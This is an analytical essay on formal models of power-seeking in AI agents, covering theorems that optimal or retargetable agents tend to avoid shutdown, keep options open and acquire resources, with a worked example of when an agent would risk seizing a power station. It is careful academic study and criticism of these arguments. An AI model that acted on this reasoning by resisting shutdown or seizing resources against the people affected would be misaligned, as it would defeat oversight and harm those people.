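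With this repair, if we want equal power to be transitive, positions with equal power won't always be equally likely to be chosen. We can still get from the red train to the green one in two swaps, first of the coast and the mountains and then of the coast and the lake. A random traveller is equally likely to choose either train at each step, but not when choosing between the red train and the green one. Majority preference can even be circular. Travellers who want only one place choose green over red, blue over green and red over blue, each time by two to one. So even if we knew the exact distribution of goals, we might not be able to rank the trains by which is more likely to be chosen.

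### Tipping the undecided

Tarsney's fourth relation, permuted interiority, allows renaming but requires the twin's lotteries to lie in the interior of the more powerful position's set. Suppose one ticket sends the traveller to the coast with probability at least 0.6 and to each of the other places with probability at least 0.1, and lets her assign the remaining 0.2. She can then have (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) or any mixture of them, where the numbers are the probabilities of the coast, the mountains and the lake. A lake train offers only (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If we swap the coast and the lake, the lake train becomes (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is in the middle of the coast ticket's set. The coast ticket is therefore more powerful than the lake train by permuted interiority.

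The coast ticket isn't best for a traveller who wants only the lake, because it gives her at most a 0.3 chance of getting there, while the lake train gives her 2/3. So permuted interiority is not absolutely convergent. It is strictly convergent, though, because some travellers prefer the lake train to its twin but prefer the coast ticket to both. Suppose the lake is worth 1 to a traveller, the coast 0.9 and the mountains 0. The lake train is then worth 0.82 to her and its twin 0.77. The coast ticket lets her choose a 0.6 chance of the coast, 0.1 of the mountains and 0.3 of the lake, which is worth 0.84.

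Tarsney shows that there are always travellers like her. If a goal that favours the weaker position over its twin gradually changes into one that favours the twin, the two must be equally good at some point. At that point the stronger position is strictly better than both, since its set extends beyond the twin's in every direction. It must still be better for goals that favour the weaker position very slightly over the twin, and regularity gives these goals a positive probability. Without them the stronger and weaker positions would be equally likely choices, so they make the stronger one more likely. (If the twin is identical to the weaker position, ordinary inclusion already ranks the stronger position higher.) The proof needs at least three outcomes because, with only two, the agent would have to become indifferent to everything before its preference could reverse.

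Permuted interiority still misses some easy cases. A random traveller prefers a ticket for the mountains or the lake to a ticket for the coast with probability 2/3, whatever the distribution, because her favourite place is equally likely to be any of the three. But the ticket for two places can't give the coast any probability, so its set has no interior and permuted interiority doesn't rank the pair. Tarsney notes that somewhat weaker relations are also strictly convergent. One that works here is permuted inclusion between positions with no outcomes in common, as long as the renaming is a swap and the stronger position offers an extra lottery. Some goal values that lottery above everything the weaker position's twin offers. Since the weaker position leads to different outcomes, we can give those a utility in between. An agent with that goal prefers the weaker position to its twin and the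 stronger position to both, which makes the stronger position strictly more likely to be preferred overall.

Such cases may be common. Gallow argues that a real agent might care about how it reached an outcome as well as about the outcome. For instance, an agent calculating digits of π might mind having taken a break. If we include the agent's choices in the description of outcomes, no two positions it chooses between share an outcome. Inclusion and interiority then never apply, which leaves only comparisons that allow renaming.

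### A veto or a preference

The travel company also sells a veto ticket. The customer rules out one place, and the company sends her to one of the other two with equal probability. Like the preference ticket, the veto ticket is better than the basic ticket for every customer who isn't indifferent. Does the preference ticket or the veto ticket give her more power?

| Utilities of the three places | Veto ticket | Preference ticket |
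|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

In Tarsney's terms, a customer who is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while a customer who is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome.

So no ranking of all positions can be even weakly convergent. If a ranking puts the veto ticket at least as high as the preference ticket, a counterexample is a population in which 99 per cent of customers value one place at 1 and the others at 0, with the favourite equally likely to be any of the three, and the rest have independent and uniform utilities. This distribution is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, but at least 99 per cent of customers choose the preference ticket. If the ranking puts the preference ticket at least as high, a counterexample is a population in which 99 per cent instead value two places at 1 and the third at 0, since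 those customers all choose the veto ticket. A complete ranking must do one or the other, so one of these populations is a counterexample to it. Tarsney gives a similar pair of positions for any larger number of outcomes.

Both tickets give the customer real influence over where she goes, so one can't reply that this effect has nothing to do with power. That reply was possible for the red and green trains, which had the same effect but offered the traveller no choice.

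We can easily invent a number that ranks the tickets, but the one Tarsney considers brings back the distribution over goals that we were trying to avoid. It is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give that set. The veto ticket scores 0.69 and the preference ticket 0.65. Taking this average amounts to averaging over agents who each want only to bring about some set of outcomes, with every set equally likely.

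Which ticket is better for a customer depends on how much she values her second choice relative to the other two places. If we rescale her utilities so that her favourite place is worth 1 and her least favourite 0, and call the value of the remaining place *b*, the veto ticket is worth (1 + *b*)/2 and the preference ticket 3/5 + *b*/5. The veto ticket is therefore better when *b* is above 1/3. If utilities are independent and uniform, *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so customers choose the veto ticket with probability 2/3. Before rescaling, the veto ticket is worth 0.625 on average and the preference ticket 0.6.

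Independence alone would not have settled the question. Suppose each place is independently worth 1 to the customer with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Customers who don't value all three equally then choose the veto ticket with probability *p*, so the answer still depends on *p*.

Gallow's conditions do settle which ticket is the more likely choice, because they make every goal as likely as its mirror image, in which the best place becomes the worst and *b* becomes 1 − *b*. At least one of these two numbers is above 1/3, so the veto ticket is better for at least one goal in each pair, and for both if *b* is between 1/3 and 2/3. As long as some goals fall in that range, the veto ticket is the more likely choice. But this answer assumes that agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, which is what we didn't know.

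The earlier choice between a ticket for reliable trains to two towns and a ticket for unreliable trains to ten depended on the same unknown, so POWER ranked the tickets differently under different distributions over goals.

### Are the positive results trivial?

Gallow's remark that free birthday candles are useful too was about power as getting what one wants, but it may seem to apply here as well. Inclusion holds exactly when no goal would favour the smaller set, so it is unsurprising that agents tend not to choose the smaller set. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, although his definitions of power, unlike the one Gallow has in mind, don't depend on the agent's ends.

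Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose a customer can exchange her basic mystery ticket for a preference ticket, at some risk that the company will send her straight to her least favourite place. Whatever her goal, she will accept any risk below 1 in 6. By contrast, a traveller who wants only to reach the coast gains nothing from the open ticket and would take no risk to get it. Like the open ticket, the birthday candle adds something to an agent's options, but an agent that has no use for candles won't take any risk to get one. Interiority picks out the advantages that every agent would take some risk to get, and this seems a good answer to the comparison with candles.

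We can't tell from the ranking how much risk customers would accept to be able to name a place. If naming a place raised its probability from 1/3 to only 0.34, some customers would refuse a 1 in 200 risk to do so. Gallow's main concern was whether agents would find power worth what they had to risk or give up for it, and that depends on how much extra influence they would get.

Tarsney also replies that these simple relations cover more specific goals, including survival and perhaps resources. His argument about information is the simplest. Suppose a traveller knows that one of two trains goes to the coast and the other to the mountains, but not which is which. Whichever train she takes, she has an even chance of reaching each place. If she reads the timetable, she can reach either place for certain, and she can still get the even chance by tossing a coin. An agent can always ignore what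 it learns, so free information never removes a lottery from the set it can choose from. This is another way to understand Good's theorem.

The results that involve renaming are harder to call trivial, because similar claims are false. The southern line shows that a random agent does not always favour a position that offers a renamed copy of another position's options and something extra, though it would be natural to expect this. The red and green trains show that some kinds of renaming don't work at all.

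Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He finds it "not surprising" that artificial agents would seek power if that means putting themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales would do the same. His objection is that the theorems compare an agent's own positions and leave out what anyone else would lose. It would stand even if the theorems were difficult and unexpected.

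Tarsney concedes that real choices usually involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly. He suggests they may still be useful approximations, just as Good's theorem is useful even though information is almost never free. This is reasonable for interiority, because every customer gains at least some minimum fraction of what she has at stake from the preference ticket, so a slight defect in the ticket wouldn't change her choice.

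Inclusion is more fragile, because part of its advantage comes from indifferent agents tossing a coin. Suppose each traveller wants only to avoid one of the coast, the mountains or home. They choose the open ticket over the fixed ticket with probability 2/3. Now suppose the coast train on the open ticket goes astray one time in a hundred, and is then equally likely to leave them in the mountains or at home. Everyone who was indifferent now prefers the fixed ticket, and the probability of choosing the open ticket falls to 1/3.

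## Are agents with unknown goals more likely to choose the more powerful position?

When the fixed ticket came with a free lunch, the open ticket had the higher average value, but the clerk should still have expected the traveller to buy the fixed one. We got that result by assuming that nine travellers in ten prefer the coast, but a position with a higher average value can be the less likely choice even if we treat every outcome alike.

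### A detour through trade school

Suppose a student can spend a year at college, which qualifies her for either of two careers, or a year at trade school, which qualifies her for a third. She can still go to college after trade school. Once she starts a career, she stays in it for good. A year in each career is worth some number between 0 and 1 to her, with every number equally likely, and a year at either school is worth 0.

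If she is very patient, a one-year delay hardly matters. After trade school she can have the best of three careers, which is worth 3/4 on average, and after college she can have the best of two, which is worth 2/3. So trade school has more POWER, the normalised average of a position's best achievable value across goals. But going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals, because each career is equally likely to be her favourite and two of the three are college careers. If she prefers one of those two, trade school would only delay her by a year.

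She doesn't have to be extremely patient for this to happen. With a discount rate of γ, trade school has a POWER of 1/2 + γ²/4, which is more than 2/3 if γ is above about 0.82. College is the better first step for two thirds of goals at every discount rate. (If a year at trade school were also worth something between 0 and 1, some very patient students would go there just to enjoy it, and the two first steps would be equally likely.)

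The average and the frequency differ because only the average depends on how much she gains or loses. When the third career is her favourite, trade school gets her a career worth 3/4 on average instead of 1/2. That happens a third of the time, so it adds 1/12 to the average, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. In the other two thirds of cases trade school is a mistake, but a patient student loses very little by it. The average and the frequency can differ much more than this. If college led to ten careers, trade school would still have slightly more POWER, at 11/12 against 10/11, but going straight to college would be best for ten goals in eleven.

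Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability that it is best for a randomly drawn goal. They use an environment of this shape to prove that one action can lead to more POWER than another yet have a lower optimality probability. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of a position's values, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. So it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER, and no theorem could show that they usually move to the reachable state with the most POWER.

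### Goals in matching pairs

We can still ask when most goals favour the position with more options. There are infinitely many possible goals, so we need some way to count them. Turner and colleagues count within groups called orbits. A goal here is an assignment of rewards to states, and its orbit is the set of all assignments we can get by shuffling those rewards among the states. If three states have rewards 3, 1 and 0, the orbit has six members. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, it has only three, because swapping the two zeros changes nothing.

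In their terminology, one action is optimal for "most" goals compared with another if, in every orbit, at least as many goals make only the first optimal as make only the second optimal. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. But the condition must hold in every orbit, so it doesn't matter which rewards we start with. If an observer considers all goals within each orbit equally likely, as Tarsney assumes in his symmetric distributions, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

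We can also shuffle an observer's beliefs. If the observer is fairly sure that an agent wants to reach the coast, the orbit includes the beliefs of someone equally sure that it wants to reach the mountains. If the observer thinks every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit contains only the observer's actual beliefs. Whatever holds for most of that orbit then holds for those beliefs.

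A simplified version of the environment that Turner and colleagues use shows why more options can produce a majority. An agent at a junction can enter a left wing or a right wing, and can't come back. Each wing has two rooms, and the agent enters by the first. On the right, it can stay in either room indefinitely. On the left, it can stay in the first room, but if it visits the second it has to return immediately to the first.

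Now exchange the rewards of the two first rooms, and exchange the rewards of the two second rooms. This permutation gives every goal a partner. The table shows two goals with their partners, and the average reward per step that a very patient agent could get in each wing:

| | Left, first room | Left, second room | Right, first room | Right, second room | Best on the left | Best on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
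| Goal A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A's partner | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Goal B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B's partner | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Goal A favours the left wing, and its partner favours the right. Every goal that favours the left wing has such a partner because, as in the argument about twins, the right wing offers everything the left wing does once we swap the names of the rooms.

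No two goals have the same partner, because repeating the exchange brings back the original goal. So at least as many goals favour the right wing as the left. The right wing can get a clear majority because some goals, such as B, favour it and so do their partners. B and its partner both favour the right wing because the agent can stay in the second room only there.

### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues turn this argument into a general theorem about two actions, with two conditions. First, the paths available after one action must include a copy of the paths available after the other. The copy is made by swapping the names of states in pairs, and it must match the original step by step. Second, the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking one of those two actions now. Otherwise, a third action might lead to the same states and become the best choice after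 the swap. If both conditions hold, the action with more options is optimal for most goals at every discount rate.

The student's choice doesn't meet the first condition. She can get to the college careers through trade school, but a year late, so those paths aren't copies of the ones that go straight to college. Her case is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem.

A similar result holds for POWER. If one state's paths include a copy of another's (ignoring paths that are never strictly best), the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over goals, again at every discount rate.

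These results compare only two actions or states at a time. Suppose the agent at the junction could also switch itself off. Suppose too that the right wing was better than the left under most goals, and the left wing was better than switching off under most goals. It wouldn't follow that all three ranked in that order under most goals, because the two majorities might not consist of the same goals.

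### Where a patient agent ends up

Few environments contain copies that match step by step. Turner and colleagues get more widely applicable results by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Even a thousand-year delay doesn't change this average. It depends only on how the agent divides its time between states in the long run, for example by staying in one room forever or by spending half its time in each of two.

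Their theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose one set includes a copy of the other, and no other pattern that could be uniquely best shares a state with either set. Then, for most goals, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. The student can settle in either of two college careers or in the trade career. If she cares only about her long-run average, she should therefore end up in a college career for two thirds of goals.

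The theorem doesn't cover how she gets there. A student who doesn't mind delay may go to trade school on the way to a college career, since both routes give her the same average. We can infer her first step only if it rules out one of the two sets. If trade school disqualified her from college, college would have more POWER (2/3 against 1/2) and would be the best first step for two thirds of goals. Turner and colleagues think forks like this are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. At such a fork, the branch with more POWER is also the best choice for more goals, provided one branch's long-run patterns include a copy of the other's.

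### Staying switched on

The result about shutdown is a special case. Suppose there are at least two states in which an agent could remain forever, and we pick one of them. If the agent maximises its average reward, then for most goals, ending up somewhere else is at least as good. With only two such states, the goals may split evenly. With three or more, there are some orbits in which a strict majority of goals favour ending up elsewhere.

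An agent that tends not to stay in the state we picked may still pass through it. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will tend not to, but it may still walk across the middle. Shutdown is different if we represent it as a terminal state, because the agent can never leave such a state and can only end up elsewhere by never entering it. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the player can walk into a ghost and die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other final situations. Staying alive is optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to these situations, although few of those ways resemble the game's actual scoring.

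The assumption about patience is important. Suppose an agent can switch itself off now, or walk down a corridor to two rooms and stay in whichever it prefers. It can't stay in the corridor. The rewards for the corridor, the two rooms and being off are 0, −1, −10 and −100 in some order, so there are 24 possible goals in the orbit.

An agent that cares only about its long-run average ignores the corridor, so it switches itself off only if being off is better than both rooms. This is true for 8 of the 24 goals. If γ is 1/2, the next step has as much weight as all later steps together, so staying on is worth the average of the corridor and the better room. Switching off is then always better for the 12 goals where being off is worth 0 or −1, and staying on is always better where being off is worth −100. If being off is worth −10, switching off is better only when the corridor is worth −100, which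 adds 2 goals. The less patient agent therefore switches itself off for 14 of the 24 goals.

Most of this orbit favours shutdown because an agent that stays on has to pass through the corridor, and a very low reward there can outweigh all the rewards that follow. The theorem that covers every discount rate doesn't apply, because no path that begins in the corridor is a copy of the path where the agent is off from the next step onwards. Thorstad restates the theorems with an example in which an agent can enter either of two rooms or be shut down, and says that avoiding shutdown is favoured in this sense at every discount rate. That claim is too strong, because each room has an entrance where the agent can't stay, like our corridor.

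Turner and colleagues partly answer the question of how patient an agent must be. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so if an action leads to strictly more POWER when γ is 1, it also does when γ is close enough to 1. They leave proving a similar result about which actions are optimal to future work.

### Why the number of options isn't enough

We can't just count the options on each side. Suppose one ticket takes a traveller to the coast for certain, and another lets her choose between two trains. The first train goes to the mountains with probability 0.7 and to the lake with probability 0.3, and the second has these probabilities reversed.

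If the traveller wants to reach only one of the three places, the second ticket is better for two of the three possible goals. If she would instead be happy anywhere except one place, the second ticket is better when she wants to avoid the coast. When she wants to avoid the mountains, or when she wants to avoid the lake, the coast ticket is certain to satisfy her, while the second ticket does so with probability 0.7. The ticket with fewer options is therefore better for two of these three goals.

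The theorems don't apply because neither unreliable train is a renamed version of the certain one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such irregular probabilities can make the theorems' conditions hard to meet, and they hope later work will cover sets of options that are almost copies. They expect exact copies to be more common in the simulated environments researchers use, which tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can reliably reach any of three identical rooms, its long-run patterns divide into three matching sets.

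Their theorems also don't specify how large the majority is. In 2021 they asked whether a million suitable permutations would produce a stronger tendency than one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that they can. Suppose the larger set of options contains *n* copies of the smaller one, and the swap that produces each copy leaves the other copies unchanged. Then, within an orbit, at least *n* goals favour the larger set for each goal that favours the smaller. If going right leads to 500 times as many end states as going left, at least 500 times as many goals favour going right as favour going left.

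The tendency to avoid shutdown may therefore be very strong for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. If there is one way to be off and a thousand other states in which the agent could settle, goals that favour staying on outnumber goals that favour shutdown by at least a thousand to one. Turner (2022) infers in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that "the vast majority" of objective functions would favour plans that avoid shutdown. Counts like this one support that claim for patient agents in suitable environments, if we give every goal in an orbit equal weight. They don't establish whether designers or training would produce those goals equally often.

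### Agents that settle for good enough

So far we have assumed that the agent finds the best plan for its goal, but real agents often don't. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency to choose the more powerful position doesn't require the best plan. It depends on whether we can redirect the agent's choice by changing its goal.

They call a decision procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation turns every goal that makes it more likely to pick from the first set into a goal that makes it more likely to pick from the second. By the same pairing argument as before, each orbit then contains at least as many goals of the second kind as of the first. If *n* permutations do this and never produce the same goal twice, each orbit contains at least *n* times as many.

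In their smallest example, Pac-Man can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him in some order. We can compare a maximiser with a satisficer, which picks at random from all the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3.

| Utility of death, apple and cherry | Maximiser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
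| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximiser dies in the first two rows. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns the first row into the third and the second into the fifth. Swapping those of death and the cherry turns the first row into the last and the second into the fourth. Each goal that leads to death therefore corresponds to two different goals that lead to survival, with no overlap, so four goals lead to survival and two to death.

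The satisficer always finds two outcomes good enough. If death is one of them, it survives half the time, and if death is worth 0, it always survives. So two goals make survival more likely than death, none makes death more likely, and four give a tie. This satisfies the theorem, since two is at least twice zero. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the goals favour survival here too, but only a third do. If we raise the threshold to 8, only the best outcome is good enough, and the satisficer behaves like the maximiser.

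The same is true of any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the larger set contains the copies and the swaps don't change which options are available overall. The names of the outcomes don't affect such a procedure, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being picked. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include an agent that samples a few options and takes the best of them, one that is more likely to pick an option the better it is, and one that always picks the worst option.

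An agent that ignores its goal, picks one of the three final outcomes at random and then brings it about also survives two times in three. The theorem is therefore very general, but it doesn't always describe an agent pursuing a goal. The maximiser avoids the ghost when it prefers fruit, whereas the random agent avoids it only because two of the three outcomes happen to be fruit. An agent that instead picked each move at random might run into the ghost much more often.

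So an agent needs some competence, but it doesn't have to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards they consider for collecting items, so it can't be retargeted to outcomes outside that room. A better explorer that stays in the first room to get a key would leave to get a sword if we swapped the rewards for the two items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since we judge algorithms partly by how many different tasks they can learn.

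The prediction also depends on what the goals reward. At the start of the game, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down the ladder. If its possible goals assign rewards to the first move, the four other moves are four copies of going down, so at least four times as many goals favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. If its possible goals instead assign rewards to the screen it sees after a thousand steps, most of them favour the ladder, because the player can reach far more screens by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli find an agent less worrying if we can retarget it only over its actions and not over final outcomes, but they add that it would also be less useful.

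## Do these definitions support the argument that agents will acquire resources?

An agent could keep its own options open and still leave everyone else alone, so the claim that it will try to get more money, energy and computing power than it started with is more worrying. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a "drive" to acquire resources, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, mention an early example, Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's view, adds that if others already have the resources, systems will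 be motivated to take them through means ranging from trade to murder.

We can set out the informal argument, which Bostrom shares, like this:

1. Resources widen the range of things an agent can do.
2. A wider range of abilities serves most goals.
3. So agents with most goals will acquire resources.

The formal definitions support both premises under some idealisations. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because they leave out what an agent must spend, risk or give up to get the resources.

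### Money as a larger menu

Kreps's theorem about menus applies to saving. In his two-period budget model, someone spends part of her money today and saves the rest, which determines what she can choose from tomorrow. With more money left, she can still buy everything she could have bought with less, so a preference for flexibility implies that more money is never worse.

Suppose our traveller has 100 dollars. Tomorrow a trip to the coast will cost 50 dollars and a trip to the mountains 80. If she spends nothing today, she can choose either trip. If she spends 40 dollars on a concert tonight, she can afford only the coast. With probability 0.7 she will want the coast, which will then be worth 1 to her. Otherwise the mountains will be worth 1 and the coast 0.5. The menu with both trips is worth 1, and the menu with only the coast is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so she should skip the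 concert only if it is worth less than 0.15 to her.

This supports the first premise, except that extra money makes no difference if it doesn't add anything to her menu. If these trips are all she can buy, 79 dollars is no better than 50. The example also shows why the conclusion needs more than the two premises. Preference for flexibility is a preference between budgets for tomorrow, holding today fixed. It implies that she would be glad to find 40 dollars in the street, but not that she should miss a good concert to save that much.

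### A universe divided into regions

Kreps's saver can keep her money but can't get more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that can acquire resources. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at each time step. At each step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones.

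When the agent has finished, it halts everywhere. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states:

U(*s*) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, and it chooses the plan with the highest utility.

"Resources" covers more than energy and matter. For example, technology can count as a resource that the agent must have before it can turn ore into steel. The regions affect one another only through the shared pool, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can ask what the agent will do in a region it doesn't care about, which might be the region where people live.

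They call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if each action gives back all the resources the agent put in and at least one action also produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of actions that give back what they use is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. But the definition excludes solar panels unless they return the resources used to build them within a single time step, so we have to imagine steps long enough for such investments to do this.

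Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan does not use. Then the agent can add the cheap lunch to that plan and do just as well, so at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak prediction, because another optimal plan may leave the region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result when the resources are useful elsewhere. Let *u* be the most total utility the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from this one. If the agent could achieve more than *u* in those regions by using what a cheap lunch produces, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region achieves at most *u* elsewhere, and the region contributes the same utility whatever the agent does there. The plan that takes the resources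 therefore achieves more utility overall.

The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there. Suppose an agent values the state of each region between 0 and 1, and the resources from one region would add 0.2 to what it can achieve in each of the others. If there are nine others, it gains 1.8. It can't lose more than 1 in the region it takes resources from, so it will take them regardless of its goal for that region. If there are four others, it gains 0.8, and whether it takes the resources depends on its goal.

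These theorems apply to each goal separately, so they don't require a probability distribution over goals, but they also don't show how many goals meet their conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that most agents will have a strong incentive to acquire resources. This inference also assumes that extra resources would help with most goals, which is close to the second premise of the informal argument. They aimed to state the assumptions of Omohundro's argument precisely, and they acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds that argument obvious.

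### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also claim that intelligent agents will tend to seize all available resources. Their general theorems don't imply this, because an agent that picks up one useful pebble and otherwise leaves a region alone counts as having taken resources from it. The claim is true in their example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a string of bits.

The agent can burn any bit, whether 0 or 1, to get one unit of energy, which permanently destroys the bit. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may care more about 1s in some regions than in others.

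Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 1010, and the agent cares only about another region, whose bits are 0000. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two into 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can change all four of its own into 1s, so it burns the people's bits. In general, if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits, the agent will burn all or all but one of the people's bits.

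If the agent also cares about 1s in the people's region, the people may be no better off. The agent will change the 0s there into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0, so people who wanted the pattern 1010 still lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent's concern for what happens in a region protects the people there only if the agent cares about the right things.

Frank Tipler suggested that powerful systems would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could collect energy both in the asteroid belt and on Earth, and would leave the Earth alone only if its resources weren't worth the effort of taking them. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

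Their reply works well in the model, where the agent can act in every region at every step, so its work on Earth never delays its work in space. A real agent might have to choose between the two. If we treated its attention as another resource, there would be a cheap lunch on Earth only if the agent had attention to spare. The model also has no penalty for delay, since only the final state matters, and no uncertainty about whether an action will succeed. Other agents appear only as part of the regions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent can predict how those agents will respond.

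### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney supports the first premise by arguing that all-purpose resources, survival and information each give an agent a larger set of lotteries to choose from. Each argument requires some idealisation.

If an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same lottery as it would if it were dead, survival gives it more power by inclusion, so agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose survival. Tarsney adds that survival will typically give more power by interiority too, which would mean that every agent in his model prefers it. This seems too strong, because interiority fails if death rules out even one possible outcome, and death always does so if the outcomes include whether the agent is still running next year. An agent that wants above all to be dead, for example, doesn't prefer survival. The claim about inclusion may not hold exactly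 either, since an idle agent still uses electricity and people may behave differently while it is switched on, so the lottery may not be the same as if it were dead.

Free information never removes a lottery from the set, because the agent can ignore the information. Real information is rarely free, though. Tarsney extends this reasoning to cognitive improvements that help an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. Here we also have to assume that the improvement leaves the agent's goals unchanged.

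Tarsney is more cautious about resources. Money, energy or computing power gives an agent more power by interiority if it helps the agent pursue whatever end it has, but he admits that assuming this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The assumption requires that a richer agent can do everything a poorer one can, which is roughly true if it can throw its money away and nobody objects. The richer agent must also be able to use the money to make any outcome more likely. Someone who wants to own nothing can give away a fortune, but returning stolen money doesn't help someone who wants never to have taken anything. If outcomes include how the agent got its resources, neither inclusion nor interiority applies.

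### How much risk is a stronger position worth?

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or try to get more resources. Let V be the expected utility of its present position, S that of the stronger position it would have if it succeeded, and F the utility of what happens if it fails. If it fails with probability *p*, it should try when

(1 − *p*)S + *p*F > V, which is the same as *p* < (S − V)/(S − F).

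Tarsney uses a choice like this to show that agents may run risks to gain power. The largest acceptable risk depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent that runs a small workshop could try to seize a power station, and it will be shut down if it fails. We can give shutdown a value of 0 and consider three possible goals:

| Goal | Stay in the workshop (V) | Control the power station (S) | Largest acceptable risk |
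|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten paperclips | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Supply a city with paperclips | 0.60 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | 0.10 | 0.80 | 88% |

All three agents would be better off with the power station, which is consistent with the second premise. But if trying to acquire it has a one in five chance of failure, the agent that wants only ten paperclips should stay in its workshop.

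Suppose the attempt also uses up time and materials worth 0.05, whether or not it succeeds. The first agent would gain nothing even if success were certain, and the second should accept a risk of at most 28%. If the second agent could instead buy enough electricity to raise the value of its present position to 0.8, it should seize the power station only if the risk is below 11%, or about 6% if the attempt still uses up 0.05. Seizing the station might also end the agent's trade with the city, which would reduce S.

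The formal definitions rank positions an agent could be in, and they apply to an attempt to gain resources only if we include these drawbacks and risks in the lotteries it leads to. Once we do, the attempt rarely offers everything that staying put does. So the definitions give much stronger support to the claim that resources are useful for most goals than to the claim that most agents will try to take them. Tarsney considers it especially important to calculate how likely an agent would be to seek power when it had a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. The calculation would require a well-motivated distribution over goals and an estimate of what the agent would lose.

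### When power is nearly absolute

Drawbacks and risks matter less when the potential gain is large enough. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get every possible lottery, including all those available from any other position, so no agent can do better from another position.

Absolute power avoids much of the difficulty we had in ranking the mystery tickets, where customers who were easy to please preferred to veto one place and customers who were hard to please preferred a better chance of their favourite. With absolute power, each customer goes to her favourite place. If that place is worth 1 to her and her least favourite is worth 0, the preference ticket is worth at most 0.8. So whatever her goal, she should give up that ticket for a chance of absolute power if the risk of ending up in her least favourite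 place is below 1 in 5.

The veto ticket is different because it guarantees that a customer can avoid one place. If she wants only to avoid the lake, the ticket already gives her everything she wants, so she would accept no risk to gain absolute power.

No real agent will have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power will be nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. For example, suppose a ticket takes the customer to the place she names with probability 0.98 and to each of the other two with probability 0.01. This ticket is better than the veto ticket unless her second choice is worth more than about 0.98 to her. It is slightly worse for the customer who wants only to avoid the lake, because it gives her a 0.01 chance of going there.

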